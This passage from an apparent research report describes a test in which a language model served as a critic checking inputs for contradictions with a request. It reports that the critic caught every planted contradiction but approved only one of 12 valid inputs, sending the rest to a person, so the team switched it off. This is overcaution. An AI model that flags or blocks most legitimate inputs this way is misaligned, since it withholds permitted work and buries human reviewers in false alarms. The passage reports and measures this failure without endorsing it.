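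Taverniers and colleagues also tried using a language model as a critic to look for contradictions between the input and the request. In a separate test, it found all 12 planted contradictions that the fixed checks had missed. But it approved only one of 12 valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a person. At these rates, if one input in ten were wrong, the critic would flag more than 90 of every 100 inputs, but only 10 of those would be wrong. They left the critic switched off in their main tests.
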